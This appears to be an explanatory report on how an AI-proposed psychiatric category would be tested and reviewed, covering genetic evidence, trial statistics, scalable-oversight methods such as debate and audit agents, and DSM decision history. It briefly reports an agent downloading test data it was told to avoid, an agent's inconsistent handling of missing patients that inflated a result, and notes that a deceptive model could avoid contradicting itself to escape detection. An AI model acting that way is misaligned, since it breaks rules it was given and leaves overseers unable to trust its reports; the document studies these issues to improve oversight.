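*Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders*, by Andrew Grotzinger and colleagues, started from existing diagnoses instead of looking for new groups. The data covered 1,056,201 people with a diagnosis. On average, five genetic factors accounted for about 66% of each disorder's genetic variance. One factor combined schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and another combined major depression, anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder. Within each of these two factors, the researchers found very few places in the genome linked to only one disorder.

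In The Mental Elf's *Shared genetic patterns found across 14 psychiatric disorders*, Sophie Webb describes the other three factors: a compulsive factor that includes anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder, a neurodevelopmental factor that includes autism, and a factor for substance use. Some disorders belong to more than one factor. Anxiety disorders, for example, fall under both the compulsive factor and the one that includes depression. In a later test of the five-factor pattern, *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* found that an earlier model still fitted well after researchers updated the data on bipolar disorder, depression and posttraumatic stress disorder.

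These results give an agent some reason to look for categories that cut across depression and anxiety. They don't support any particular category, including group A, because the study, like the Reddit forum study, can only regroup the labels it started with.

Unreliable diagnosis could also create some of the overlap. Suppose two disorders have unrelated genetic causes, but 20% of the people recorded as having each one really have the other. The genetic signal for each recorded diagnosis would then be 80% from one disorder and 20% from the other, and the correlation between the two signals would be (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.47. Webb reports that the five factors still fitted when the researchers left out cases based on people's own reports of a diagnosis. This is some evidence against misdiagnosis as the explanation, but the field trials suggest that clinicians' diagnoses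 of depression and anxiety contain many errors too. Misdiagnosis is less likely to explain the overlap between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which clinicians tell apart more reliably.

Another limitation is that the researchers could run the full analysis only on people of European descent. In the much smaller African data, the correlations between disorders were not significant. Webb attributes this to the sample size, so the result is not evidence that the pattern differs, but it is still unknown whether the pattern holds for most of the world's population.

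To support group A with genetic evidence, the agent would have to find a genetic difference that general risk of mental illness does not explain. It could follow the method in *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders*, which separates the genetic effects that 11 disorders share from those that remain for each disorder.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

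Suppose 60% of patients in group A recover on either drug, compared with 40% of other patients. A doctor could use the category to tell patients what to expect, but not to choose between the drugs. It would help with that choice only if the difference in recovery rates between the drugs depended on the group.

The reviewer therefore arranges a trial with 400 new patients, 200 in group A and 200 outside it. Chance decides which drug each patient receives, so that there are 100 patients in each of the four combinations. The invented results look encouraging:

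| | Response to drug 1 | Response to drug 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Other patients | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The agent's claim is about the gap between the two differences, 20 points. Each of the four percentages is uncertain, and all four uncertainties enter into it. The standard error is

√((0.55 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 100) = 0.098

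or about 10 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 points, so the result is only just significant. The category might be very helpful or almost useless. Even if the true gap is exactly 20 points, nearly half of all trials this size would fail to detect it.

The reviewer would need about 750 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap. A gap of 10 points, which would still matter to patients, would take about 3,000. Many antidepressant trials are too small for this, and an agent that searches their results for groups that respond differently will mostly find chance patterns. If it tries 20 unrelated groupings, on average one will pass the usual significance test even if none is related to response. The reviewer's trial is more credible because the claim sheet listed the group and the drugs in advance.

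Unreliable assignment of patients to the category also increases the number of patients a trial needs. If errors are equally common in both directions, a kappa of 0.60 shrinks a true gap of 20 points to 20 × √0.60, or about 15.5 points. The trial would then need about 1,250 patients instead of 750.

Even if a larger trial confirmed the gap, psychiatrists might not need the new category. Suppose drug 1 beats drug 2 by 25 points in patients with depression, but the two drugs work equally well in patients with an anxiety disorder. If 80% of group A have depression, compared with 20% of the others, drug 1 will have a 20-point advantage in group A and a 5-point advantage elsewhere. Psychiatrists could then get all the useful information from the diagnosis they already make. Severity could also explain the gap, although the agent built group A to be largely independent of the total score.

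The reviewer checks this by first predicting each patient's response to each drug from the DSM diagnosis and the total symptom score, and then adding group membership. The category has to improve the predictions for patients who were not used to build the model. It also has to predict response better than the continuous score it is based on, which is how many more or fewer sleep symptoms a patient has than expected. If it doesn't, the cut-off between group A and everyone else only loses information. Most of the 40 patients who changed groups within a week probably had scores near that cut-off.

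Finally, the reviewer works out how many more patients would get better if psychiatrists used the category to choose a drug. If they gave everybody drug 1, 55% of group A and 40% of the others would respond, or 47.5% overall if the groups are the same size. Giving the others drug 2 instead would not change the total, because 40% of them would respond to that drug too. Using the category might spare some patients a drug with worse side effects, but it would increase the number who respond only if the others did better on drug 2. For example, if 35% of the others responded to drug 1 and 45% to drug 2, choosing by category would help 50% of all patients, while giving everyone drug 1 would help 45%.

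## Reviewing a proposal with AI help when experts disagree

The file on group A now holds three claim sheets, answers from 4,000 patients, the results of a 400-patient trial and thousands of lines of the agent's code. A psychiatrist who knows depression well may be unable to check the statistics, and a statistician may not notice that a question about sleep is badly worded. An AI model could help both of them, but they would have to judge whether its help is any good.

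"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided. Most tests of these methods use questions with known answers so that researchers can measure how often reviewers are right. Questions about psychiatric categories have no known answers, so only some of the methods' benefits carry over.

### Consultation, critique and debate

In consultation, a reviewer asks a model a question and the model argues for an answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In many experiments, researchers assign the model a side, so that it argues for the wrong answer half of the time. In "open" consultation, the model argues for its own answer, as it would in ordinary use. If a reviewer always believes the model, they will be right 50% of the time in the first version and as often as the model in the second. Open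 consultation is therefore much harder for a new method to beat.

In critique, a model lists the faults in a piece of work and the reviewer checks them. This helps when a fault is easier to confirm than to find. For example, if the model flags that one of the agent's tables covers 3,800 patients and another covers 4,000, anyone can confirm it within a minute.

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones against an equally capable opponent. Suppose one copy cites a published trial as evidence that drug 1 works better for people with insomnia. If the trial found no difference, the other copy can quote the passage with that result, and the judge only has to read it.

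Suppose two copies of an AI debate whether group A is a valid category. One argues that it is, because membership predicts response to treatment. The other argues that it isn't, because patients vary continuously and nobody has found a mechanism. Both could be right about the evidence and still disagree about which standard of validity to use, and neither can settle that by quoting a passage. A judge who works with the DSM would probably favor the first argument, while a judge who wants a biological mechanism would favor the second, so the verdict would reflect the judge's standard more than the facts about the patients.

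Critique and consultation may both fail to settle which criteria matter most. A model could find every arithmetic error in the proposal and still be unable to show that treatment response matters more than family history. But it could set out the best case for each view, which might help reviewers understand why a rival school disagrees with them.

### Reviewers who already know the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of AI help on questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

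In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with the model and then answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion, which amounts to a one-round debate. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer.

The model was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 cases in all, and people got 72 of these right. Their overall accuracy implies that they got about 100 of the other 576 wrong, even though the model had those right, so they lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained.

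Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy (73% with them, 69% without). It improved accuracy when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They cite a similar 2024 result from Kenton and colleagues, who used language models as judges. In that study, however, debate also made the judges less accurate when the model was right.

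In 20 of the 72 cases where people caught the model's errors, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed that it contradicted itself, or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often, and a deceptive one could deliberately avoid it, so errors could be harder to catch this way.

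The second study gave people more time and better sources. 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful. Ten other people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

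People were more confident in the AI's answer after their web search, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. If nine of an answer's ten claims are true, a reader who checks a few will usually find support and may trust the conclusion more, even though it depends on the false one. Misleading web pages could have had the same effect, so the study does not prove that confirmation bias was the cause.

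Some earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found that people did worse on factual questions if they had more than one exchange with the model. The successful participants may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest, which stops helping once the model knows everything they know. Debate has also beaten consultation in experiments where the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any method beat open consultation.

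The models in these studies are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers have more reason to defer to them, but the remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

Reviewers of group A already know what the agent concluded, so the review resembles open consultation from the start. One precaution is to have reviewers judge the evidence before they read the agent's interpretation. For example, they could receive the trial results with the groups labeled X and Y and the drugs labeled P and Q, and write down what they conclude.

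### Searching the agent's records for errors

Whether the agent analyzed its data correctly is a factual question, even if the validity of the category is not. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes a research agent that saves every query, result and version of its code. Scientists can use separate "audit agents" to search these records, for instance to find where a number in the final report came from.

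Queen and colleagues tested whether this helps people find errors. They planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper about one of the agent's projects, after discarding candidates that were too obvious or almost impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. The four with an audit agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for the four with only the paper and the code.

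The figure of 14 is very uncertain because the four people in the comparison group found only one planted error between them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been 7. They were not allowed to use AI tools, so the study cannot show that an audit agent is better than an ordinary chatbot with access to the same files. Reviewers with an audit agent still missed about 90% of the planted errors. The audit agents probably helped, but a reviewer who finds three errors this way should expect more.

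A second experiment tested the audit agents without human reviewers. Each agent had to identify the 25 false claims among 50. Queen and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of false claims an agent caught with the share of the claims it flagged that were false. A perfect score is 1. The strongest model scored 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. The reviewer of group A should therefore insist on the agent's complete records, including its failed analyses.

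Audit agents also found errors that nobody had planted. One discovered that the research agent had downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. Another found that the agent in a genetics project had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters. An agent working on psychiatric symptoms might similarly treat "restless sleep" and "restlessness" as the same complaint because both contain "restless".

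The planted errors all misrepresented the agent's work in the paper, so an auditor can detect them by comparing the paper with that work. That comparison would not reveal that the 40 questions were a poor choice. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that being able to search the records doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is correct.

### Judging the quality of a proposal

Reviewers also have to decide whether a proposal is good, which they can't do by checking records. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well AI models make this kind of judgment, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, so on a scale like kappa's, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures are 0.20 and 0.54.

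With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The proposals were not about psychiatry, but these results are a good reason not to let a model decide whether group A should be a category.

People may find it hard to judge taxonomies too. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI methods on papers that experts had already sorted into 156 taxonomies for computer science survey articles. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts' groups and 0 is chance, the best method scored 0.19 and the worst 0.01. People then rated the methods' taxonomies for 25 of the topics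 from 1 to 100, and gave the best and worst methods 52.9 and 47.6 for validity.

People gave only slightly lower ratings to taxonomies that had almost nothing in common with the experts' groupings. Perhaps they paid more attention to whether the headings made sense than to which papers were under them. But the experts' taxonomies are not a perfect standard either, because another team might have arranged the same papers differently for good reasons.

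Researchers sometimes report high agreement on a narrower task. In *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews*, Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) used AI to extend an expert taxonomy of privacy concerns with material from about 600,000 app reviews. Two people judged whether each of 300 reviews was relevant to privacy and security, with a kappa of 0.87. When two people marked the phrases that expressed a concern in 140 reviews, kappa was 0.78. These figures show that people can recognize a complaint about privacy, but not that the taxonomy divides such complaints sensibly. Likewise, the kappa of 0.60 for group A doesn't show that experts agree the group should exist.

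Writing down experts' standards can improve agreement among them. Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges, interviews senior experts about their reasoning and turns it into written rules. Other experts apply the rules to examples, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces their labels. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method on AI-written answers about the news, which the experts assessed for neutrality and source quality. Agreement among the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.69 to 0.83, and the AI judges' F1 scores against the experts' consensus ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. The company was testing its own method, but the results suggest that written rules can make some kinds of expert judgment fairly consistent.

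The method is less suitable for psychiatry when experts disagree about the rules themselves. Goldfarb and colleagues call such cases "reasonable pluralism" and refer them to a larger group of experts. If that group can't agree either, the majority decides. A six-to-five vote then produces the same label as a unanimous one, so an AI judge that learns from the labels gets no information about how close the vote was. Replacing one HiTOP researcher on the panel with a network researcher might reverse the label, even with no change in the patients.

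### Ruling out wrong answers

Experts often know that an answer is wrong without knowing which answer is right. A cardiologist may be certain that a patient does not have heart disease but not know what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from judgments like this.

Suppose each question has four options, exactly one of which is right. For each question, an expert names one of the three wrong options at random, and the AI turns out to have picked that option 10% of the time. Whenever the AI is wrong, there is a one in three chance that the expert has named the option it picked. The AI must therefore be wrong three times as often as this happens, or 30% of the time. Its accuracy is

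1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%

With K options, the 3 becomes K − 1. Nobody has to know the right answer to any of these questions.

Yin and colleagues pick one of the four options at random and ask a specialist in that area whether it is right. If the specialist says no, they have a randomly chosen wrong option. If the specialist says yes, they have the right answer and put the question in a separate set.

Knowing that one option is wrong gives less information than knowing the right answer, so the method needs more questions. A researcher needs about 386 wrong options (100 × (1 + 2 / 0.70)) to estimate an accuracy of 70% as precisely as with 100 right answers.

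The estimate is also too high if the experts name the most obviously wrong option instead of a random one, because the AI will seldom have picked it. Suppose the AI's true accuracy is 70% and, when it is wrong, the experts name its choice only one time in six. The AI will then have picked the named option on 5% of the questions, and the formula will give an accuracy of 85%.

Disputed constructs violate a more basic assumption, that exactly one option is right. Suppose the options are four ways of classifying patients with depression and anxiety, and each has supporters in one school and critics in the others. If each school supplies the same number of experts, they may reject each classification equally often. Whichever one the AI picks will then be the rejected option 25% of the time, and the formula will give an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.25, or 25%. Every AI would get this score and appear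 to be guessing at random, however good or bad its choices were.

The method may still be useful for factual questions about group A. For example, some patients may report so many sleep symptoms because they have sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night. A sleep specialist can rule this out with an overnight recording without knowing what else might be causing the insomnia. The questions would need careful wording, though, because a patient's poor sleep can have more than one cause.

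### Grading the AI where the answer is known

A reviewer can't check the agent's categories against the true ones, but can test the agent on simulated patients whose true condition is known. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) does this for heart disease. It generates "worlds", each with 54,000 simulated people who have genetic data, blood protein measurements and health records. A fifth of them also have heart scans. Each person has a hidden disease severity that affects the scans and records. An agent has to construct its own measure of the disease from the raw data and then work out which proteins cause it. Nine AI models each worked on 20 worlds with three different budgets for simulated experiments, making 540 attempts.

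In 349 attempts, the agent produced a measure that the researchers could compare with the hidden severity. Some agents had first checked their measure against other signs of disease, such as deaths or calcium in the arteries. Their measures had an average correlation of 0.66 with the hidden severity, compared with 0.40 for the rest. The strongest models also tended to do these checks, so the difference may reflect the model more than the checking. A fairer test would use the same model throughout and randomly assign which attempts include a check.

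The agents were better at individual analyses than at drawing conclusions from them. The two best models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each found 64% of the proteins that caused disease, but they scored only 40 and 35 out of 100 overall. Every world contained a protein that made heart scans look better while shortening people's lives. Opus 5 wrongly listed it as a cause of the disease in 44 of 60 attempts, although in 30 of these it warned that a treatment acting on the protein would reduce survival. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the agent reasoned well. Two weaker models each once found exactly the right proteins by screening for correlations, which are poor evidence of causation, and still scored 75.

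A reviewer could build a similar test for psychiatry. Suppose the agent receives 20 sets of simulated answers, ten with three distinct groups of patients and ten with only a smooth spread. In some of the smooth sets, patients differ mainly in severity, because that pattern misled the agent in its first proposal. The agent reports groups in nine of the ten sets that contain them and in one of the ten that don't. If the reviewer had thought there was a 20% chance that a real set of patients contained groups, a report of groups from this agent would raise it to 69% (0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1)).

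This calculation assumes that the real patients resemble the simulated ones in every way that affects the agent's performance. It also covers only whether the groups exist, not whether they are diseases or help in choosing a drug.

A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one. If an agent can't recover the severity of illness assigned to each simulated patient, there is little reason to trust its account of real patients. A good result shows that the agent can find the kind of structure the programmers built in, which in DrugTargetWorld was one true severity for each person. Margolis and colleagues note that clinical medicine has no such reference point, and that an agent whose measure departs from an accepted definition is not necessarily wrong. Psychiatrists disagree about what the true structure would consist of, so no simulation can show that an agent will choose the right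 one.

### A review of group A

The reviewer invites eight experts, two from each of the four research programs that Zautra compared: the DSM, HiTOP, network research and the Research Domain Criteria. None of them helped to develop the proposal. They follow this protocol:

1. Before looking at the evidence, the experts list the questions they need to answer. If all eight can agree on an observation that would settle a question, they treat it as factual. Otherwise they treat it as a question of standards or values.
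2. Each expert judges the evidence alone, with the groups and drugs relabeled, and writes down a verdict before seeing the agent's interpretation.
3. Two AI models debate each factual question, and an audit agent searches the records. Every claim must come with a passage or a line of code that the experts can open. The models should come from different developers, although models trained on much the same text may still share mistakes.
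4. For the other questions, a model drafts the best case for each school, and the experts from that school correct it. Nobody declares a winner.
5. The experts judge the evidence again, and the reviewer keeps both sets of verdicts along with the reasons for any change.

The reviewer also plants ten errors in the file, similar to those in the DiscoveryAgent study, and tells the experts that it contains planted errors. The experts find six of the ten, along with three genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the experts have found about 60% of the genuine ones too, so there were probably five and two remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it will be too low if the genuine errors are harder to find. The reviewer removes the planted errors after the review.

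One of the real errors changes the trial's result. Ten patients in group A who were taking drug 2 had stopped coming to appointments, and the agent's analysis counted all ten as not having responded. One debating model defends this, correctly, as a cautious and common practice. The other model points out that, in the code for the remaining three combinations of group and drug, the agent used each missing patient's last visit instead. The experts confirm this in the code. Five of the ten patients had responded to drug 2 at their last visit, so applying the same rule to them raises the response rate from 35% to 40%. The gap that supports the agent's claim falls from 20 points to 15, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 34 points, so the result is no longer statistically significant.

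The debate worked well here because the experts could check the decisive point for themselves. Other questions ended differently:

| Question | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent treat missing patients the same way throughout the trial? | Factual | No; all eight experts agree, and the gap is now 15 points |
| Does a paper the agent cites show that drug 1 improves sleep? | Factual | No; all eight agree that the paper is about a different drug |
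| Does sleep apnea explain the extra sleep symptoms in group A? | Factual | Unknown; patients would need overnight recordings |
| If the gap were confirmed, would it make group A a valid category? | Standard of validity | The two DSM experts say yes; the other six say no, for three different reasons |
| Would sparing some patients side effects justify asking every new patient 40 questions? | Value | Five say yes, three say no |

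When experts disagree on validity, the reviewer lists each rating with the expert's research program and reasons, rather than averaging the ratings. Suppose the two DSM experts rate the case for validity at 9 out of 10, and the other six rate it at 2. The average is 3.75, which suggests mild doubt, a view nobody on the panel holds. If the reviewer had invited two more DSM experts instead of the HiTOP researchers, the average might have been 5.5. The HiTOP researchers object that a continuous sleep score would probably predict response better than a group defined by a cut-off. The network researchers and the experts on the Research Domain Criteria object that the proposal lacks the kind of evidence their own programs require.

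Finally, the reviewer asks each expert what result would change their mind. The HiTOP researchers would accept the group if membership predicted drug response in new patients better than the continuous score did. The DSM experts would withdraw their support if the gap between the drugs disappeared in a larger trial. A trial with about 1,350 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, and its data would allow a first comparison of the group with the continuous score. The trial would not satisfy the experts on the Research Domain Criteria, who would still want to know which biological system differs in group A.

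## Deciding whether to adopt the category

The experts who reviewed group A agree on some important facts but not on whether those facts make the group a valid category. Someone still has to decide whether psychiatrists should use it. The American Psychiatric Association has made such decisions for decades, and four of them show how much these decisions depend on things other than evidence.

### Homosexuality and the definition of a disorder

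The DSM's second edition, published in 1968, listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Gay activists began disrupting the American Psychiatric Association's meetings in 1970. They could point to a 1957 study in which the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported on personality tests of 30 gay men and 30 straight men, none of them in therapy. Experts who read the results could not tell the two groups apart. Psychoanalysts such as Irving Bieber and Charles Socarides replied that homosexuality came from disturbed family relationships and that treatment could change it. Much of their evidence came from gay men in psychoanalysis, who were probably unhappier than most gay men.

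Robert Spitzer, who sat on the Association's committee on diagnoses, argued that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or impairs social functioning. Many gay people were content and functioned well, so homosexuality did not qualify. The Board of Trustees removed it from the diagnostic manual on December 15, 1973. Opponents forced a referendum, and in April 1974 the members upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810. A diagnosis for gay people who were distressed by their orientation stayed in the manual, under changing names, until 1987.

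Hooker's results made it hard to claim that gay men were generally maladjusted. But an analyst could accept those results and still call homosexuality a disorder under a different definition, so the Association also had to decide what "disorder" should mean.

An algorithm can find people who reliably differ from others, but such a difference is not necessarily a disorder. Left-handed people also differ reliably from others, and left-handedness is not an illness. Anyone proposing a new disorder therefore has to explain what harm the condition does, and whether that harm comes from the condition or from how other people treat those who have it. A language model is a poor authority on these questions because it can reproduce the assumptions in its training data. The psychiatric literature of 1970, for example, would have given a model plenty of support for classifying homosexuality as a disorder.

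### A personality model that stayed out of the main text

By 2012 many researchers had lost faith in the DSM's ten personality disorders. Patients often met the criteria for several at once. Borderline personality disorder requires at least five of nine symptoms, so 256 different combinations of symptoms qualify for the diagnosis. A work group for DSM-5 proposed that clinicians first rate how impaired a patient's sense of self and relationships were, and then rate 25 personality traits. Six of the ten disorders would remain, each defined by a combination of impairments and traits.

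The DSM-5 task force supported the model. Critics found it too complicated for everyday practice and too little tested, and two members of the work group resigned over it. On December 1, 2012, the Board of Trustees kept the ten old categories in the main text and put the new model in a later section for measures and models that need more study.

The World Health Organization (WHO) made a different choice in the 11th edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which took effect in 2022. It replaced the separate personality disorders with a rating of severity and optional descriptions of traits. The WHO had several more years of research to draw on, but much of the evidence was the same.

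A model that fits patients better can be rejected in favor of one that clinicians already know how to use. An AI agent should turn its model into a rule that a clinician can apply in an ordinary appointment, and then test that rule, because good results for the full model don't show that the simpler rule works.

### Grief and the choice of a threshold

Under DSM-IV, clinicians generally did not diagnose major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death, unless the patient had particularly serious symptoms such as suicidal thoughts. DSM-5 dropped this exception in 2013. Supporters of the change argued that depression after a death looks much like depression after a divorce or job loss, for which the manual made no exception. They also argued that some bereaved people were missing out on treatment. Opponents, including Allen Frances, who had led the work on DSM-IV, feared that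 doctors would treat normal grief as an illness.

The Association later added a separate diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder, for grief that does not ease. *Iterative Revision of the DSM* (Appelbaum, Leibenluft and Kendler, 2021) describes how the Association approved it. One research group submitted the proposal with new data. The reviewers wanted more data and the views of a rival group, so in June 2019 the Association brought both groups together with an independent panel. They agreed on criteria, and both groups tested these on data they already had. After public comment and some rewording, the Association's leaders approved the diagnosis, more than two and a half years after the submission. It appeared in DSM-5-TR in 2022.

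Adults can be diagnosed with prolonged grief only if the death was at least 12 months ago. Aftab (2026), in *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis*, argues that this limit makes little clinical or scientific sense and seems to have come from fear of a public backlash. Oddly, a widow can now be diagnosed with major depression two weeks after her husband's death but has to wait a year to be diagnosed with prolonged grief.

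Still, data alone cannot determine a single correct limit. Suppose 100 bereaved people meet the symptom criteria after six months, and 40 of them recover by the end of the year without help. A 12-month limit spares those 40 an unnecessary diagnosis but makes the other 60 wait six more months for theirs. Researchers can estimate these numbers, but someone has to decide how to weigh one group's interests against the other's. If an AI proposes a limit, it should report how many people each alternative would affect and which mistake it was trying to avoid.

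### Attenuated psychosis syndrome and the cost of false alarms

Some people, many of them teenagers, have mild psychotic symptoms, such as suspecting that strangers are watching them while doubting that it's true. A work group preparing DSM-5 considered a diagnosis called attenuated psychosis syndrome for people with such symptoms who were distressed enough to seek help. Supporters pointed out that these people were already suffering and that early care might keep them from getting worse. Critics feared stigma and the needless use of antipsychotic drugs, since most people with the syndrome would not develop a psychotic disorder within the next few years. The DSM-5 field trials included too few of these patients to show whether ordinary clinicians could diagnose the syndrome reliably. In 2012 the work group recommended further study, and DSM-5 listed the syndrome as a condition needing it.

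Much of the evidence had come from specialist clinics, and a category can perform far worse elsewhere. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic will develop psychosis. The criteria are met by 80% of those 300 (240 people) and 25% of the other 700 (175 people), so about 58% of those diagnosed will develop psychosis. If family doctors apply the same criteria to 1,000 patients of whom only 10 will develop psychosis, 8 of the 10 will meet them, but so will about 248 others, and only about 3% of those diagnosed will develop psychosis.

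An agent that learned from specialist clinics' records could make the same mistake on a much larger scale, so its developers should test the category on the kind of people it would be applied to.

### How a proposal reaches the manual

The American Psychiatric Association used to revise the whole DSM at long intervals, but it now accepts proposals at any time. According to its *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*, anyone can propose adding, deleting or modifying a diagnosis. Most proposals must include reasons for the change, data on validity, reliability and clinical utility, and an account of possible harm. Minor corrections and clarifications need no data. For a new disorder, the Association also looks for little overlap with existing diagnoses and more benefit than harm.

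Five review committees, each covering a broad area of psychiatry, report to a Steering Committee. If enough evidence supports a proposal, the Association posts it for public comment. The Steering Committee then sends its recommendation and a summary of the comments to the Board of Trustees, which can reject the proposal.

Appelbaum, Leibenluft and Kendler, who led the Steering Committee, report that it received 29 proposals between November 2017 and November 2020. Only one led to a new diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder. The committee returned 17 with requests for more data, and nobody had resubmitted any of them by November 2020. Another proposal was for a diagnosis of suicidal behavior. The committee decided that such behavior can occur with many disorders or with none, so it added a code that lets clinicians record it without diagnosing a disorder.

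Even a category proposed by leading experts can have trouble getting into the DSM. Postpartum psychosis is a severe illness that begins soon after childbirth and carries a risk of suicide and infanticide. According to Aftab's summary, reproductive psychiatrists argue for a separate diagnosis because the risk of a first episode of psychosis or mania rises tenfold after birth and patients respond very well to lithium and electroconvulsive therapy. Clinicians currently have to record the illness as another disorder with a note about its timing. It still had no entry of its own in October, when Mirhom (2026) argued for one in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?* Aftab blames its absence on an excessive demand for evidence and vetoes by insiders. The Association's caution keeps out weak categories, but it also means that a category's absence from the DSM is poor evidence against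 it.

### Where an AI-made proposal would run into trouble

Before submitting anything, an author has to sign the American Psychiatric Association's *Confidentiality and Copyright Agreement Disclosure form*. An AI agent can't be legally responsible for a signature, so a person would have to take responsibility for the proposal. All authors must declare financial ties from the previous three years to any organization with an interest in psychiatric diagnosis. If the agent's developer planned to sell an app that assigns patients to group A, an author who owned stock in the developer would have to declare it. Authors must also acknowledge help with analysis, which presumably includes help from an AI.

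The proposed wording has to be original and unpublished. An agent that posted its criteria online with its results would break this rule, and a language model might also break it by copying a phrase from an existing questionnaire without anyone noticing. Authors who submit unpublished data must say who paid for the studies. They could say who paid to collect the 4,000 patients' answers, but probably not who paid for the text that trained a commercial language model, because its developer may not disclose what that text was.

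Group A's rule is another obstacle, because a psychiatrist would need a formula to work out how many sleep symptoms to expect from a patient's total score. Ten of the 40 questions are about sleep, so a simpler rule might put patients in group A if more than a quarter of their symptoms concern sleep. That rule would move some patients into or out of the group, so the reviewer would have to test its reliability and its link to drug response again. The authors also have to keep the rule constant. If it runs inside a language model, an update to the model could change patients' diagnoses.

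Appelbaum and colleagues found that the process works best when the main research groups agree before they submit. No other research groups will have studied a category that an agent invented last month, so an independent team should at least repeat the work before anyone submits the proposal. Agents could also overwhelm the reviewers. One agent could probably write 29 proposals in a day, which is as many as the Steering Committee received in three years.

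Nobody is publicly known to have submitted an AI-made category to the American Psychiatric Association. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the Association posts only proposals that have passed its first reviews. The proposal it opened for comment in spring 2026 clarified how clinicians rate the severity of autism, according to its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5-TR)* web page.

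### The plan for the next manual

The rules may change before many such proposals arrive. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (January 28, 2026) presents five papers by a committee the Association set up in 2024. The committee wants to rename the DSM the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual* and turn it into an online document with frequent updates.

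A full assessment would have four parts, which the psychiatrist Awais Aftab explains in *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026). Clinicians would record a patient's circumstances, including income, physical illness, daily functioning and quality of life. They would add biological findings where useful ones exist. They would then make a diagnosis, which could be as broad as "psychosis" if they knew little or much more specific if they knew more. Finally, they would note symptoms that cut across diagnoses, such as anxiety.

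The biological part matters most for AI proposals, because the committee wants to have a place ready for biomarkers, which are measurable biological signs of an illness or of how it will respond to treatment. The committee's candidates include three "biotypes" of psychosis, which researchers identified from brain recordings, scans, eye movements and cognitive tests. They also include a blood marker of inflammation that is raised in about 27% of people with depression and may help in choosing an antidepressant. Another candidate is a subtype of depression, found in about a quarter of patients, with weak activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control.

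Genetic risk scores are also on the list, and they show how far a candidate can be from clinical use. People whose genetic risk scores for schizophrenia are in the top tenth have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis. If about 1% of all people develop schizophrenia, only about 2.3% of people with scores this high will.

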